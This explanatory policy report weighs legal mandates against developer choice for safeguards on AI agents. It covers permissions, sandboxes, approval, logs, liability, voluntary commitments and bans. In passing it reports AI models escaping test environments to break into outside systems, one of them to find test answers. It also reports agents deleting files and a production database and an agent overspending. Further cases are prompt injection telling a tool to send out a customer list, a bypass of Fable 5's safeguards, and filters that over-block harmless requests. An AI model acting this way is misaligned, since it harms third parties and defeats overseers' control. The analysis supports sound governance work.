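# Whether regulators should require safeguards for AI tools or leave them to developers

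## What AI tools do and what safeguards they can have

An AI tool is an AI system connected to software, accounts or equipment so that its output can change something outside the conversation. Such tools now send email, spend money, alter databases and run other software on people's behalf. Governments have to decide whether to require safeguards by law or leave them to the firms that build and buy the tools.

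A building-supplies wholesaler keeps 40,000 customer records. Many are duplicates, some addresses are years old, and some of the customers have closed. The sales manager gives an AI tool access to the database and the company's email, and tells it in one line to merge the duplicates, correct the addresses, and remove the dead accounts. The tool reads the records, makes a plan, looks up addresses on the web, and emails a few customers to ask where they have moved. It then changes and deletes entries, and finishes before lunch.

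The tool can cause harm at nearly every step. The manager never defined "dead account", and a rule such as "no order in two years" would include a customer who still owes money or has a claim under guarantee. The login may give access to the invoices as well as the customer list, so a mistaken command could affect those too. The tool may merge the records of a father and daughter who run separate businesses from one address, so that her bills go to him. Its speed makes these mistakes worse. A clerk who misunderstood the rule might spoil a dozen records before a colleague spoke up, while the tool can apply the same mistake to 6,000 in minutes.

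Text that an AI tool reads during a task can also be dangerous. For example, a stranger could use a web form to put an instruction in a record's notes field, telling the tool to send the whole customer list to an outside address. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, Altman warns that a malicious message could trick an earlier OpenAI agent that had broad permission to handle a user's email. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then posted that it had deleted files from her Mac.

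### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot could have advised the wholesaler on which records to merge, but a person would still have had to merge them. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

An agent is an AI tool that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A system that corrects a single address when a clerk presses a button is not an agent, because it chooses very little, even though it can change the database. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. The wholesaler's trouble comes from solution autonomy, because the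 manager picked the goal and left the tool to work out what counted as dead.

How freely a tool acts is also separate from how much it can affect. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate systems on both, with five levels for each. One of their examples scans new legislation continuously without approval for each step, though a supervisor reads the output and watches for exceptions. It only reads outside sources and posts briefings to an internal page, so a mistake does little damage. Another can send formal notices or update official records, but only when an official triggers the step. The cleaning job at the wholesaler combines wide freedom with the power to delete, which is the hardest combination to make safe.

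By late 2026, two agents for the general public had brought these powers to a large market. OpenAI launched one of them, Dots, inside ChatGPT in September. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reported at the launch that each Dot runs on its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps. With permission, it can also work on the user's laptop.

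Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. Meta (2026) says Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Most of its uses are free. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Setting up an account doesn't necessarily mean giving Muse access to one's inbox, but a failure that affected one account in ten thousand would still affect a thousand people.

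### The safeguards

A safeguard is any measure around an AI tool that prevents, limits or repairs harm. Some writers call such measures guard-rails or safety scaffolding. The second name can be confusing because "scaffolding" also means the software that turns a model into an agent by connecting it to a browser or a database. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word this way. Here "safeguard" refers only to the protective measures.

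The first question is whether the job needs an agent. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, or to drop low-value processes. An ordinary duplicate-finding program might do most of the wholesaler's work. Where an agent is the better choice, seven kinds of safeguard are available.

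*Limits on permissions* determine what the tool can reach and what it can do there. The wholesaler could supply a login that lets the tool edit addresses but not delete anything or open an invoice. Safin and Balta point out that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another, and that a limit inside the connecting software holds whatever the model attempts, because the software rejects forbidden commands. Users have to spend time setting up the limits, and jobs stall when the tool lacks access it needs.

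*Isolated environments* keep the tool on a separate machine, or on a copy of the data, so that its mistakes stay there. Dots and Muse both run this way. An ordinary laptop offers much less separation. Alpert (2025) argued in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that desktop operating systems were not designed with strong barriers between programs. However, an isolated tool cannot use the user's files and logins until someone gives it access, and each grant of access weakens the isolation.

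With *human approval*, the tool prepares an action and waits for a person to confirm it. One early tester of Dots had forgotten to bill a publication. According to Riley, his agent drew up the invoice and held it until he agreed. The six cyber agencies want approval for actions that are serious or hard to reverse, and TechInformed lists deleting critical records among their examples. Approval takes time and attention. Meta's executives told Axios that people who are asked to approve every small action may start doing so by reflex, which would make the safeguard much less effective.

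*Spending and rate limits* cap the money a tool can spend or the number of actions it can take in a given period. A cap of 50 deletions an hour would have given the sales manager time to spot a bad rule before it did much damage. But it would also make a correct job of 6,000 deletions take 120 hours. Caps work better for tasks where normal use is small and steady, such as household shopping, than for a yearly clear-out.

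*Activity logs* record what the tool read and did, and on whose authority. The wholesaler would need a log to know which records to restore after a bad deletion, though the log would not prevent the deletion. According to TechInformed, the cyber agencies want operators to record tool calls, memory use and decisions as well as inputs and outputs, and to hold any request to delete the logs until a human reviewer approves it. Somebody has to store and read all this. A full log of the cleaning job would also create a privacy risk, since it would amount to a second copy of the customer list. CSET noted more generally that many mechanisms that make an agent's work visible conflict with designs that protect privacy.

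*The ability to undo* can come from a backup or from what Safin and Balta call write staging, in which the tool writes its changes to a draft and the real record stays the same until a person or a later step commits them. A wrong draft can be discarded. Staging adds delay, and if a database has no draft function, the firm must build one around it. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be undone.

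*A means of stopping the tool* lets a person or a monitoring system halt it in the middle of a task. OpenAI's monitoring can pause or stop a Dot over a safety concern, and Muse's users can disconnect a service at any time. False alarms interrupt good work, and stopping a job halfway can cause new problems, such as leaving some records merged and others not. Even so, the European Union's AI Act treats stopping as especially important. Reed and colleagues observe that most of the duties it places on those who use AI systems are duties of care, but that the duty to suspend a system when monitoring shows a problem is absolute.

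Some products already combine several safeguards. When a Dot works without an assignment, its connections to the user's apps are read-only, and actions that could affect an account must first pass an automatic check. Muse has a separate program, Sentinel, that allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Combining safeguards adds more protection when they fail independently.

### Who builds, who uses and who gets hurt

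Suppose the wholesaler got its tool from its database software supplier. Four parties are then involved. The developer is the organisation that built the AI model or general-purpose agent. The deployer is the software supplier, which adapted it into a feature for cleaning records. The user is the wholesaler, which set the task. The daughter whose account was merged into her father's is a third party, someone who never chose to use the tool but can be harmed by its actions.

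Reed and colleagues divide the field in the same way, though they call the third party the "recipient". The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the user the "deployer". One organisation may hold two roles. Meta builds Muse and offers it to the public, so in this report's terms it is both developer and deployer.

The division matters because no party knows enough alone. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but has never heard of the wholesaler. The deployer is closer to where harm occurs but is often a smaller firm with less technical skill. The wholesaler knows which customers still owe it money but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. Control over the safeguards is also divided. The software company can restrict the login, while the wholesaler's staff decide whether to make a backup.

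Third parties usually have no control over any of this. A business can sometimes defend itself. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy warns it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The daughter has no similar way to protect herself.

### The two positions

A mandate is a legal duty to have safeguards, whether the law names them or leaves the choice to the firm. Its supporters would let the wholesaler use the agent, but would require someone in the supply chain to make sure a mistaken deletion can be caught or reversed. Their main argument is that the people choosing the safeguards have a reason to choose too few, because the wholesaler saves labour and the software company makes a sale, while part of the loss falls on customers who had no say. Reed and colleagues add that a user cannot manage undisclosed risks from further up the supply chain, so regulation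 must also reach the firms there. Supporters can also argue that the measures are familiar. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the cyber agencies already recommend isolation, strict limits on privileges and continuous monitoring. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes similar advice from Singapore's government, including limits on agents' powers and points at which a human must approve. Both documents are guidance, so a firm in a hurry can ignore them.

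Those who would leave the choice to developers and their customers mostly accept that safeguards are useful. They doubt that legislators can pick the right ones, at least until it is clearer what the tools can do and what users expect of them. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right office. Its designers considered having an expert approve every email, but left that step out of the working version as errors became rare, and kept human review for cases where the software's confidence was low. A law requiring approval before every email would have forced them to use the slower design. The products also change quickly. Within about two months of its launch, Dots had a cheaper plan and new underlying models. Even without a mandate, contract, negligence and agency law already apply to what these tools do. CSET's workshop report,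 written when agents were still "somewhat rudimentary", listed better measurement and a review of existing legal doctrine among the useful early steps. That advice is now dated, but there is still concern that rules may be written before enough is known.

A legislator does not have to accept either position whole. The disagreement breaks up into decisions that can go different ways:

1. Will firms provide enough protection without a legal duty? Dots and Muse came with many of the safeguards above, but both come from very large companies, and the wholesaler's supplier may be a firm of twelve people.
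2. If firms will not, should the law ban the tool, or allow it on condition that it has safeguards?
3. Should the law act now, or wait until there is more evidence of how these tools fail?
4. How grave are the plausible failures? Losing 6,000 sales contacts is a nuisance. Losing 6,000 patients' allergy records could kill someone, and the software might be identical.
5. How much would the surrounding system catch anyway, through backups, bank checks or a colleague who knows the customers?
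6. What can a human approver add, and at which step?
7. What kind of rule should it be, and which of the four parties should have to follow it?

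## Checking whether developers provide enough protection without a mandate

If firms would install adequate safeguards anyway, a mandate would cost money and change little. There is good reason to think some would. The wholesaler's software supplier, for example, can see how its customers use their records, which of them keep backups, and how often anyone needs to delete an entry, while a legislator knows none of this. The supplier also has a commercial reason to use what it knows, since a customer who loses 6,000 records will probably cancel the contract and warn others in the trade.

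The same pressure applies to the market as a whole. Security problems already hinder the adoption of agents, according to *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (January 2026) from NIST, the US standards agency. A developer who solves these problems should sell more. Business customers can also ask for proof before they sign a contract. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists at least one documented compliance standard, such as the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for 25 of the 30 prominent agents it covers. However, these standards mostly concern how a company protects data rather than how its agent behaves.

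Firms also point to existing law. TechTarget's *AI companies claim existing rules can govern agentic AI* reports a panel at which Erica Finkle, Meta's AI policy director, argued that consumer protection law, contracts and sector-specific rules can serve as guard-rails for agents, alongside a company's own security tools. For example, if a supplier advertises that its tool never deletes a record without approval, and the tool then deletes one without approval, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract or misleading advertising. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere agreed that governments should first work out where current law applies and where it leaves gaps. He also thought the risks differed by setting, since an agent inside a business becomes part of its IT system and has to meet the same security and audit requirements, while a consumer agent may encounter unpredictable content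 in an uncontrolled environment.

AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) also argues that existing law applies to agents, but lists basic questions it has yet to answer, such as when an agent's actions bind its user to a contract and how courts will divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries. Developers have tried to settle some of this in their own favour. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, observes that most of them supply their agents "as-is", and that some call an agent a "research preview" while including it in an expensive subscription. She adds that the European Union has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped consumers to sue. A large customer can refuse such terms or buy from a competitor, but the daughter whose account the tool merged into her father's has no such choice because she is not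 a party to the terms.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell offered a way to tell when the threat of a lawsuit provides enough protection. He compared liability, which makes a firm pay after it causes harm, with regulation, which constrains the firm beforehand. He argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

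Two hypothetical agents could each fail in a way that does $2 million of harm. The first writes software and can access only its buyer's files. When it fails, it wipes out work that the buyer must pay $2 million to redo. The second shops for its users and places orders with thousands of small traders who have never dealt with its developer. When it fails, it places 50,000 false orders, and each trader loses $40 on packing and postage. These figures and those in the calculation below are invented.

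*Knowledge* is a reason not to mandate safeguards for the coding agent. The buyer knows what the files are worth and whether copies exist, and the developer knows the agent's weaknesses. Because they have a contract, they can share this information. The purchasing agent's developer also understands its software better than a regulator would. But the traders understand nothing about the software, and the developer may never learn of their losses if few of them complain. A regulator that collects complaints from many traders might notice the pattern first.

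*Ability to pay* depends more on the developer than on the type of agent. One of the largest AI companies could easily pay $2 million. A twelve-person firm with $400,000 in assets could not, and any harm beyond $400,000 would cost it nothing. If that firm sold the coding agent, the buyer could at least check the firm's finances or ask it to carry insurance. The traders would not have that chance, because they did not choose the firm.

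*The chance of a lawsuit* is the clearest difference between the two agents. The coding agent's buyer has lost $2 million and knows whose product caused the loss. Few traders will sue over $40, and one who wanted to would have to discover that an agent had placed the order and then find out whose it was. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied publish stable identifiers that let websites recognise them. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can confirm where they came from.

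Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance of the $2 million failure in that year from 20% to 2%. It reduces the expected loss by $360,000 a year (18% of $2 million), so it is worth having for either agent. But the developer will compare the $100,000 with 18% of its own loss from the failure.

| Situation | Cost of the failure to the developer | Expected saving from the safeguard | Does the safeguard pay for itself? |
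|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, developer compensates the buyer in full | $2,000,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| Purchasing agent, every trader claims, developer has $400,000 | $400,000 | $72,000 | No |
| Purchasing agent, wealthy developer, one trader in 20 claims | $100,000 | $18,000 | No |

The developer must expect to pay about $556,000, or 28% of the harm, before the safeguard makes financial sense. Contracts that disclaim all liability may not change the result for the coding agent, because its buyer would lose an average of $360,000 less a year with the safer product. The buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to that much extra for it, or could spend the money on backups instead. This works only if the buyer can tell which product is safer.

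Concern for their reputation gives developers some reason to provide safeguards, but it protects users better than strangers. Joshi recounts that OpenAI's Operator, an early agent, bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest ones nearby. That user could see the charge and complain about the product by name, but a trader with an unexplained false order may not know which company to blame.

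*The cost of running each system* also favors a different approach for each agent. Lawsuits cost little until something goes wrong, while a mandate costs every developer something every year, even if all its buyers keep good backups. For the coding agent, that is a reason to rely on contracts and the courts. For the purchasing agent, the courts would be a very expensive way to settle 50,000 claims of $40 each. Older American estimates put the cost of lawyers and courts at a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives, and the ratio is likely to be worse for tiny claims. A single group action would be cheaper if somebody could identify the traders. One rule for all purchasing agents might be cheaper still, depending on how much work it requires.

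A legislator therefore has little reason to require safeguards for the coding agent, but a fairly strong reason to require them for the purchasing agent. A mandate could operate alongside lawsuits. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better for society than using either alone, because a regulator lacks knowledge of the risk and a firm may avoid paying part of the cost of a lawsuit.

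A product's name does not show which of the two cases it belongs to. The coding agent, for example, is the easy case only as long as it can reach nothing but its buyer's files. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar test incidents. When isolation fails like this, people who never bought the product can be harmed, and the argument from contracts and informed buyers does not cover them.

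### What developers disclose

The coding agent's buyer would pay more for a safer product only if it could tell which products were safer. The market argument therefore depends partly on what developers publish, which is also most of the evidence on what they do when no law compels them.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is the first public database of deployed agents. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the researchers searched the web, research papers and benchmark rankings, and chose 67 systems. They filled in 33 fields for each from public documents and asked the developers for corrections, and just over a third replied. Developers had published documentation for 70% of the systems and code for 49%. But the researchers found a formal safety policy for only 13 systems (19.4%), results of internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%), and results of external ones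 for six (9%). These percentages are shares of systems, not developers, and 18 of the 67 systems came from universities, so the figures do not describe commercial developers alone.

The newest edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers fewer agents in more depth. They limited it to 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, needed no programming skill, and had either many users or an important developer. Each agent has 45 fields, eight of them on safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries had no public information. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Half of the agents had a published safety framework, but such frameworks tend to be general. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The two editions' samples are too different for a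 comparison of their percentages to show a trend, and the second sample closed before Dots and Muse came out.

Agents for businesses had the largest share of blank safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. This is a problem for the market argument, under which business customers should be the most demanding. Some of these customers may receive test results under confidentiality agreements, but the wholesaler is too small to get that kind of attention and would have to rely on public information.

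A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because a developer may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Casper and colleagues accepted that some developers had internal practices they could not discover. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. The evidence on safeguards is more mixed than the evidence on disclosure. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Nine had documented isolation, eight had limits on what their tools could do, and seven had defences against malicious instructions hidden in text. The researchers found no documented guard-rails for nine agents. They worked from documents and did not test the agents, so they could not check how well any of these measures worked.

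Disclosing safety information does not guarantee safety either. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet it was one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. Another was Comet, a web browser from Perplexity that acts for its user. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, and security researchers showed in 2025 that it could follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. More people look for faults in popular products, so an agent may have no reported problems only because nobody has looked for them.

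The index is therefore strong evidence that buyers cannot compare agents on safety, but much weaker evidence that most agents lack safeguards. On its own, it supports requiring developers to publish test results more than it supports requiring any particular safeguard. Publication would not be enough for the purchasing agent, however, because the traders do not choose which agent sends them orders.

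### What firms do after making a promise

Public promises might narrow the gap without legislation. Companies can try different methods of keeping them and follow the same practice in several countries. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on adversarial testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well 16 signatories had kept the commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where the company's own published material showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

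The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed about a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies disclosed the most where it helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Most scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it.

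These scores can be too high or too low. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate either. Scores can also understate what companies did, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might have protected its model weights well and kept the details secret for good reason. The 53% is best understood as the share of promised actions that an outsider could confirm.

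Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this. The wording was often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor what companies did. For example, the researchers gave Meta credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They also could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour because of the promises or would have done the same things anyway. The study does not show that a mandate would have worked better, and the researchers acknowledge that there is still little evidence on how voluntary and mandatory approaches to AI compare.

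#### The September 2026 accord

The White House obtained a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. "Super intelligence" is the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models, the most advanced ones, agreed to establish:

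1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

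The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks saw the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was less enthusiastic and told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

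Basu describes the accord as industry self-regulation, adopted in response to an alarming run of safety failures. He also notes a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls do little good if managers ignore them. The outside auditor and the board committee could help with this problem, and they make the accord more specific than many of the 2023 commitments. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the public may never see them. A company that drops a layer breaks a promise but faces no penalty under the accord.

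Its coverage is a larger limitation for AI tools, because the promises concern only frontier models and the six companies that signed. HubSpot, Perplexity and Microsoft, which all have agents in the index, did not sign, and neither did the wholesaler's supplier. The supplier could not learn from an audit of a model whether it had given the tool permission to delete invoices.

#### Voluntary standards for agents

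Standards could reach those smaller firms. Under the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will produce voluntary guidelines for industry-led standards and encourage open protocols that let agents work together. NIST is also researching how to establish an agent's identity and developing security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. A good comparison would give the coding agent's buyer the information on which the market argument depends.

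NIST argues that the initiative's common standards will let people adopt agents with confidence. Industry wanted some common standards before the initiative existed. At the panel that TechTarget reported on, Finkle said that agents need a standard vocabulary to work on a task together. Other speakers had priorities that a voluntary standard might not meet. Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted human control at every level of an agent's work. Helen Toner of CSET asked for more disclosure about how developers train agents. She said this would not directly solve any particular problem but would help policymakers respond.

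Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary measures in general because they carry no penalties and are less likely to succeed when many firms have to act together. Both criticisms apply to agent identity. If every purchasing agent signed its orders, a trader could trace a false order to the agent's developer, and lawsuits would become a more serious threat. But a developer whose agent now passes for an ordinary Chrome browser would expose itself to claims it currently avoids if it chose to sign.

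## Choosing between a ban and required safeguards

Contracts, lawsuits and voluntary promises can leave third parties exposed, as with the agent that sends false orders to small traders. A legislator who wants to protect them can forbid the tool or allow it on condition that it has safeguards. The argument for allowing it has four premises:

1. The tool has real benefits, which a ban would take away.
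2. Most of its harm comes from how people connect and supervise it.
3. Safeguards can remove much of that harm, and cost less than the benefits that a ban would destroy.
4. A ban would push some users towards less supervised products.

If all four premises are true of a tool, the law should keep that tool legal and regulate how people use it. But each premise is true of only some tools.

### Testing the premises

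Benefits are easiest to measure when a tool takes over a task whose outcomes people already count, such as car crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody can tell how often those companies' cars crash.

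The wholesaler's benefit is the clerical work the agent saves, minus what an ordinary duplicate-finding program would have saved. If the simpler program does the job as well, the wholesaler loses very little from a ban on the agent. The premise also fails when the user's gain is someone else's loss, as with a tool for fraud.

*Connection and supervision* explain many of the failures that make the news. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), the California congressman Ted Lieu recounts how an agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026. When asked why, the agent said it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login details and should have asked first. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause, but a login without permission to delete would have saved the database in any case.

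The premise is false when the danger is what a malicious user can do with the model. A criminal with a model that is very good at breaking into computers will connect it to whatever he likes and supervise it closely. Limits that the user sets are useless here, so the developer has to provide the protection, for example with filters that block dangerous requests.

Safeguards of this kind have drawbacks. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this frustrates users and that probably no model can be made to resist every attempt to bypass its safeguards. Isolation can also fail. Lieu describes an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into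 Hugging Face to find the answers. The case for requiring safeguards instead of a ban fails if the remaining harm still outweighs the benefit, or if the safeguards make the tool so slow that nobody wants it.

*Displacement* depends on what else people can use. If a ban stopped the wholesaler's supplier from selling its tool, an employee might download an agent, run it on an office laptop and give it a login with full access. Nobody outside the firm would monitor it. A passenger who cannot take a robotaxi on the freeway has no unlicensed one to use instead and will probably ride with a human driver, so the effect of that ban depends on whether the human or the robotaxi drives more safely on that road, and by how much.

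### How much harm the safeguards must remove

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 wholesalers use the record-cleaning tool and that it saves each of them $5,000 a year, or $5 million in total. Without safeguards, it causes $6 million of expected harm a year, so a ban that everyone obeyed would be better than doing nothing. Safeguards would cost $1 million a year, leaving $4 million of benefit. Requiring them is therefore better than a ban if they reduce the harm to less than $4 million, which means removing more than a third of it.

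Now suppose that 30% of the wholesalers switch to an illegal product after a ban, and that this product is just as useful and just as harmful but has no safeguards. They gain $1.5 million and cause $1.8 million of harm, so the ban leaves society $300,000 a year worse off than if nobody used such tools. Required safeguards then need to remove only 28% of the harm to be better than a ban. The table shows the same calculation for a tool that does ten times as much harm.

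| Expected yearly harm without safeguards | Share safeguards must remove if everyone obeys the ban | Share they must remove if 30% of users evade it |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 33% | 28% |
| $60 million | 93% | 66% |

If everyone would obey a ban, a very harmful tool needs nearly perfect safeguards to justify keeping it legal. Evasion lowers that requirement much more for the harmful tool than for the mild one, because each user who evades the ban does so much damage. If 5% of users evaded the ban, safeguards on the $60 million tool would have to remove 89% of the harm. A legislator considering a ban on a dangerous tool therefore needs a good estimate of how many people would evade the ban.

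### When a ban is the better choice

A ban makes sense when no available safeguard removes enough harm and most people would obey the ban. The case for a ban is even clearer when the use is itself the harm. For example, some apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The app harms that person when it works as intended, so there is no malfunction for a spending cap, an activity log or an approval step to catch.

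The original list of practices banned by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act includes some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly as a result. It also includes inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Making an emotion detector more accurate would not address the objection that employers should not monitor their staff's feelings at all.

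In July 2026 the EU extended its list of banned AI practices. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes new bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December. The same amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

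According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the new prohibitions cover any system intended to make such material. They cover other systems only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A "nudifier" app is therefore illegal however carefully its maker runs it. A general image generator that could produce the same pictures stays legal if it has adequate safeguards, because a ban would also end its many other uses.

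Even a narrow ban needs careful drafting. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a clarification that altering existing material is not manipulation if the change neither exposes more of the intimate parts shown nor alters the nature of any explicit activity. Without this limit, a program that adjusted a picture's brightness might have broken the law. The European Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council and the Parliament each added a version during negotiations, and the final text describes the forbidden circumstances in more detail than either version.

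### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A regulator can also stop a product until the developer fixes a particular problem. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this to ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* explains that the Garante acted after a report of a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The Garante ordered an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, partly because OpenAI had not given people enough information.

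The Garante set out its demands on 11 April and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante's statement that OpenAI had made more information available to users and non-users in Europe and had changed or clarified several points.

The temporary ban achieved more than the fine that followed. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

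A four-week ban was enough to get OpenAI to change its practices. But ChatGPT was then a chatbot, and many of the changes were notices and explanations that a company can write quickly. A developer might need much longer to stop an agent from deleting the wrong records, and a ban would leave users without the product until then.

### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it took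 both models offline for everyone.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's position as described by Trump adviser David Sacks. Sacks called the weakness grave and said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the export control was then a last resort.

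Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and the findings minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that other public models had the same level of ability. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and the government did not publish the order.

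On 26 June, Commerce let a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

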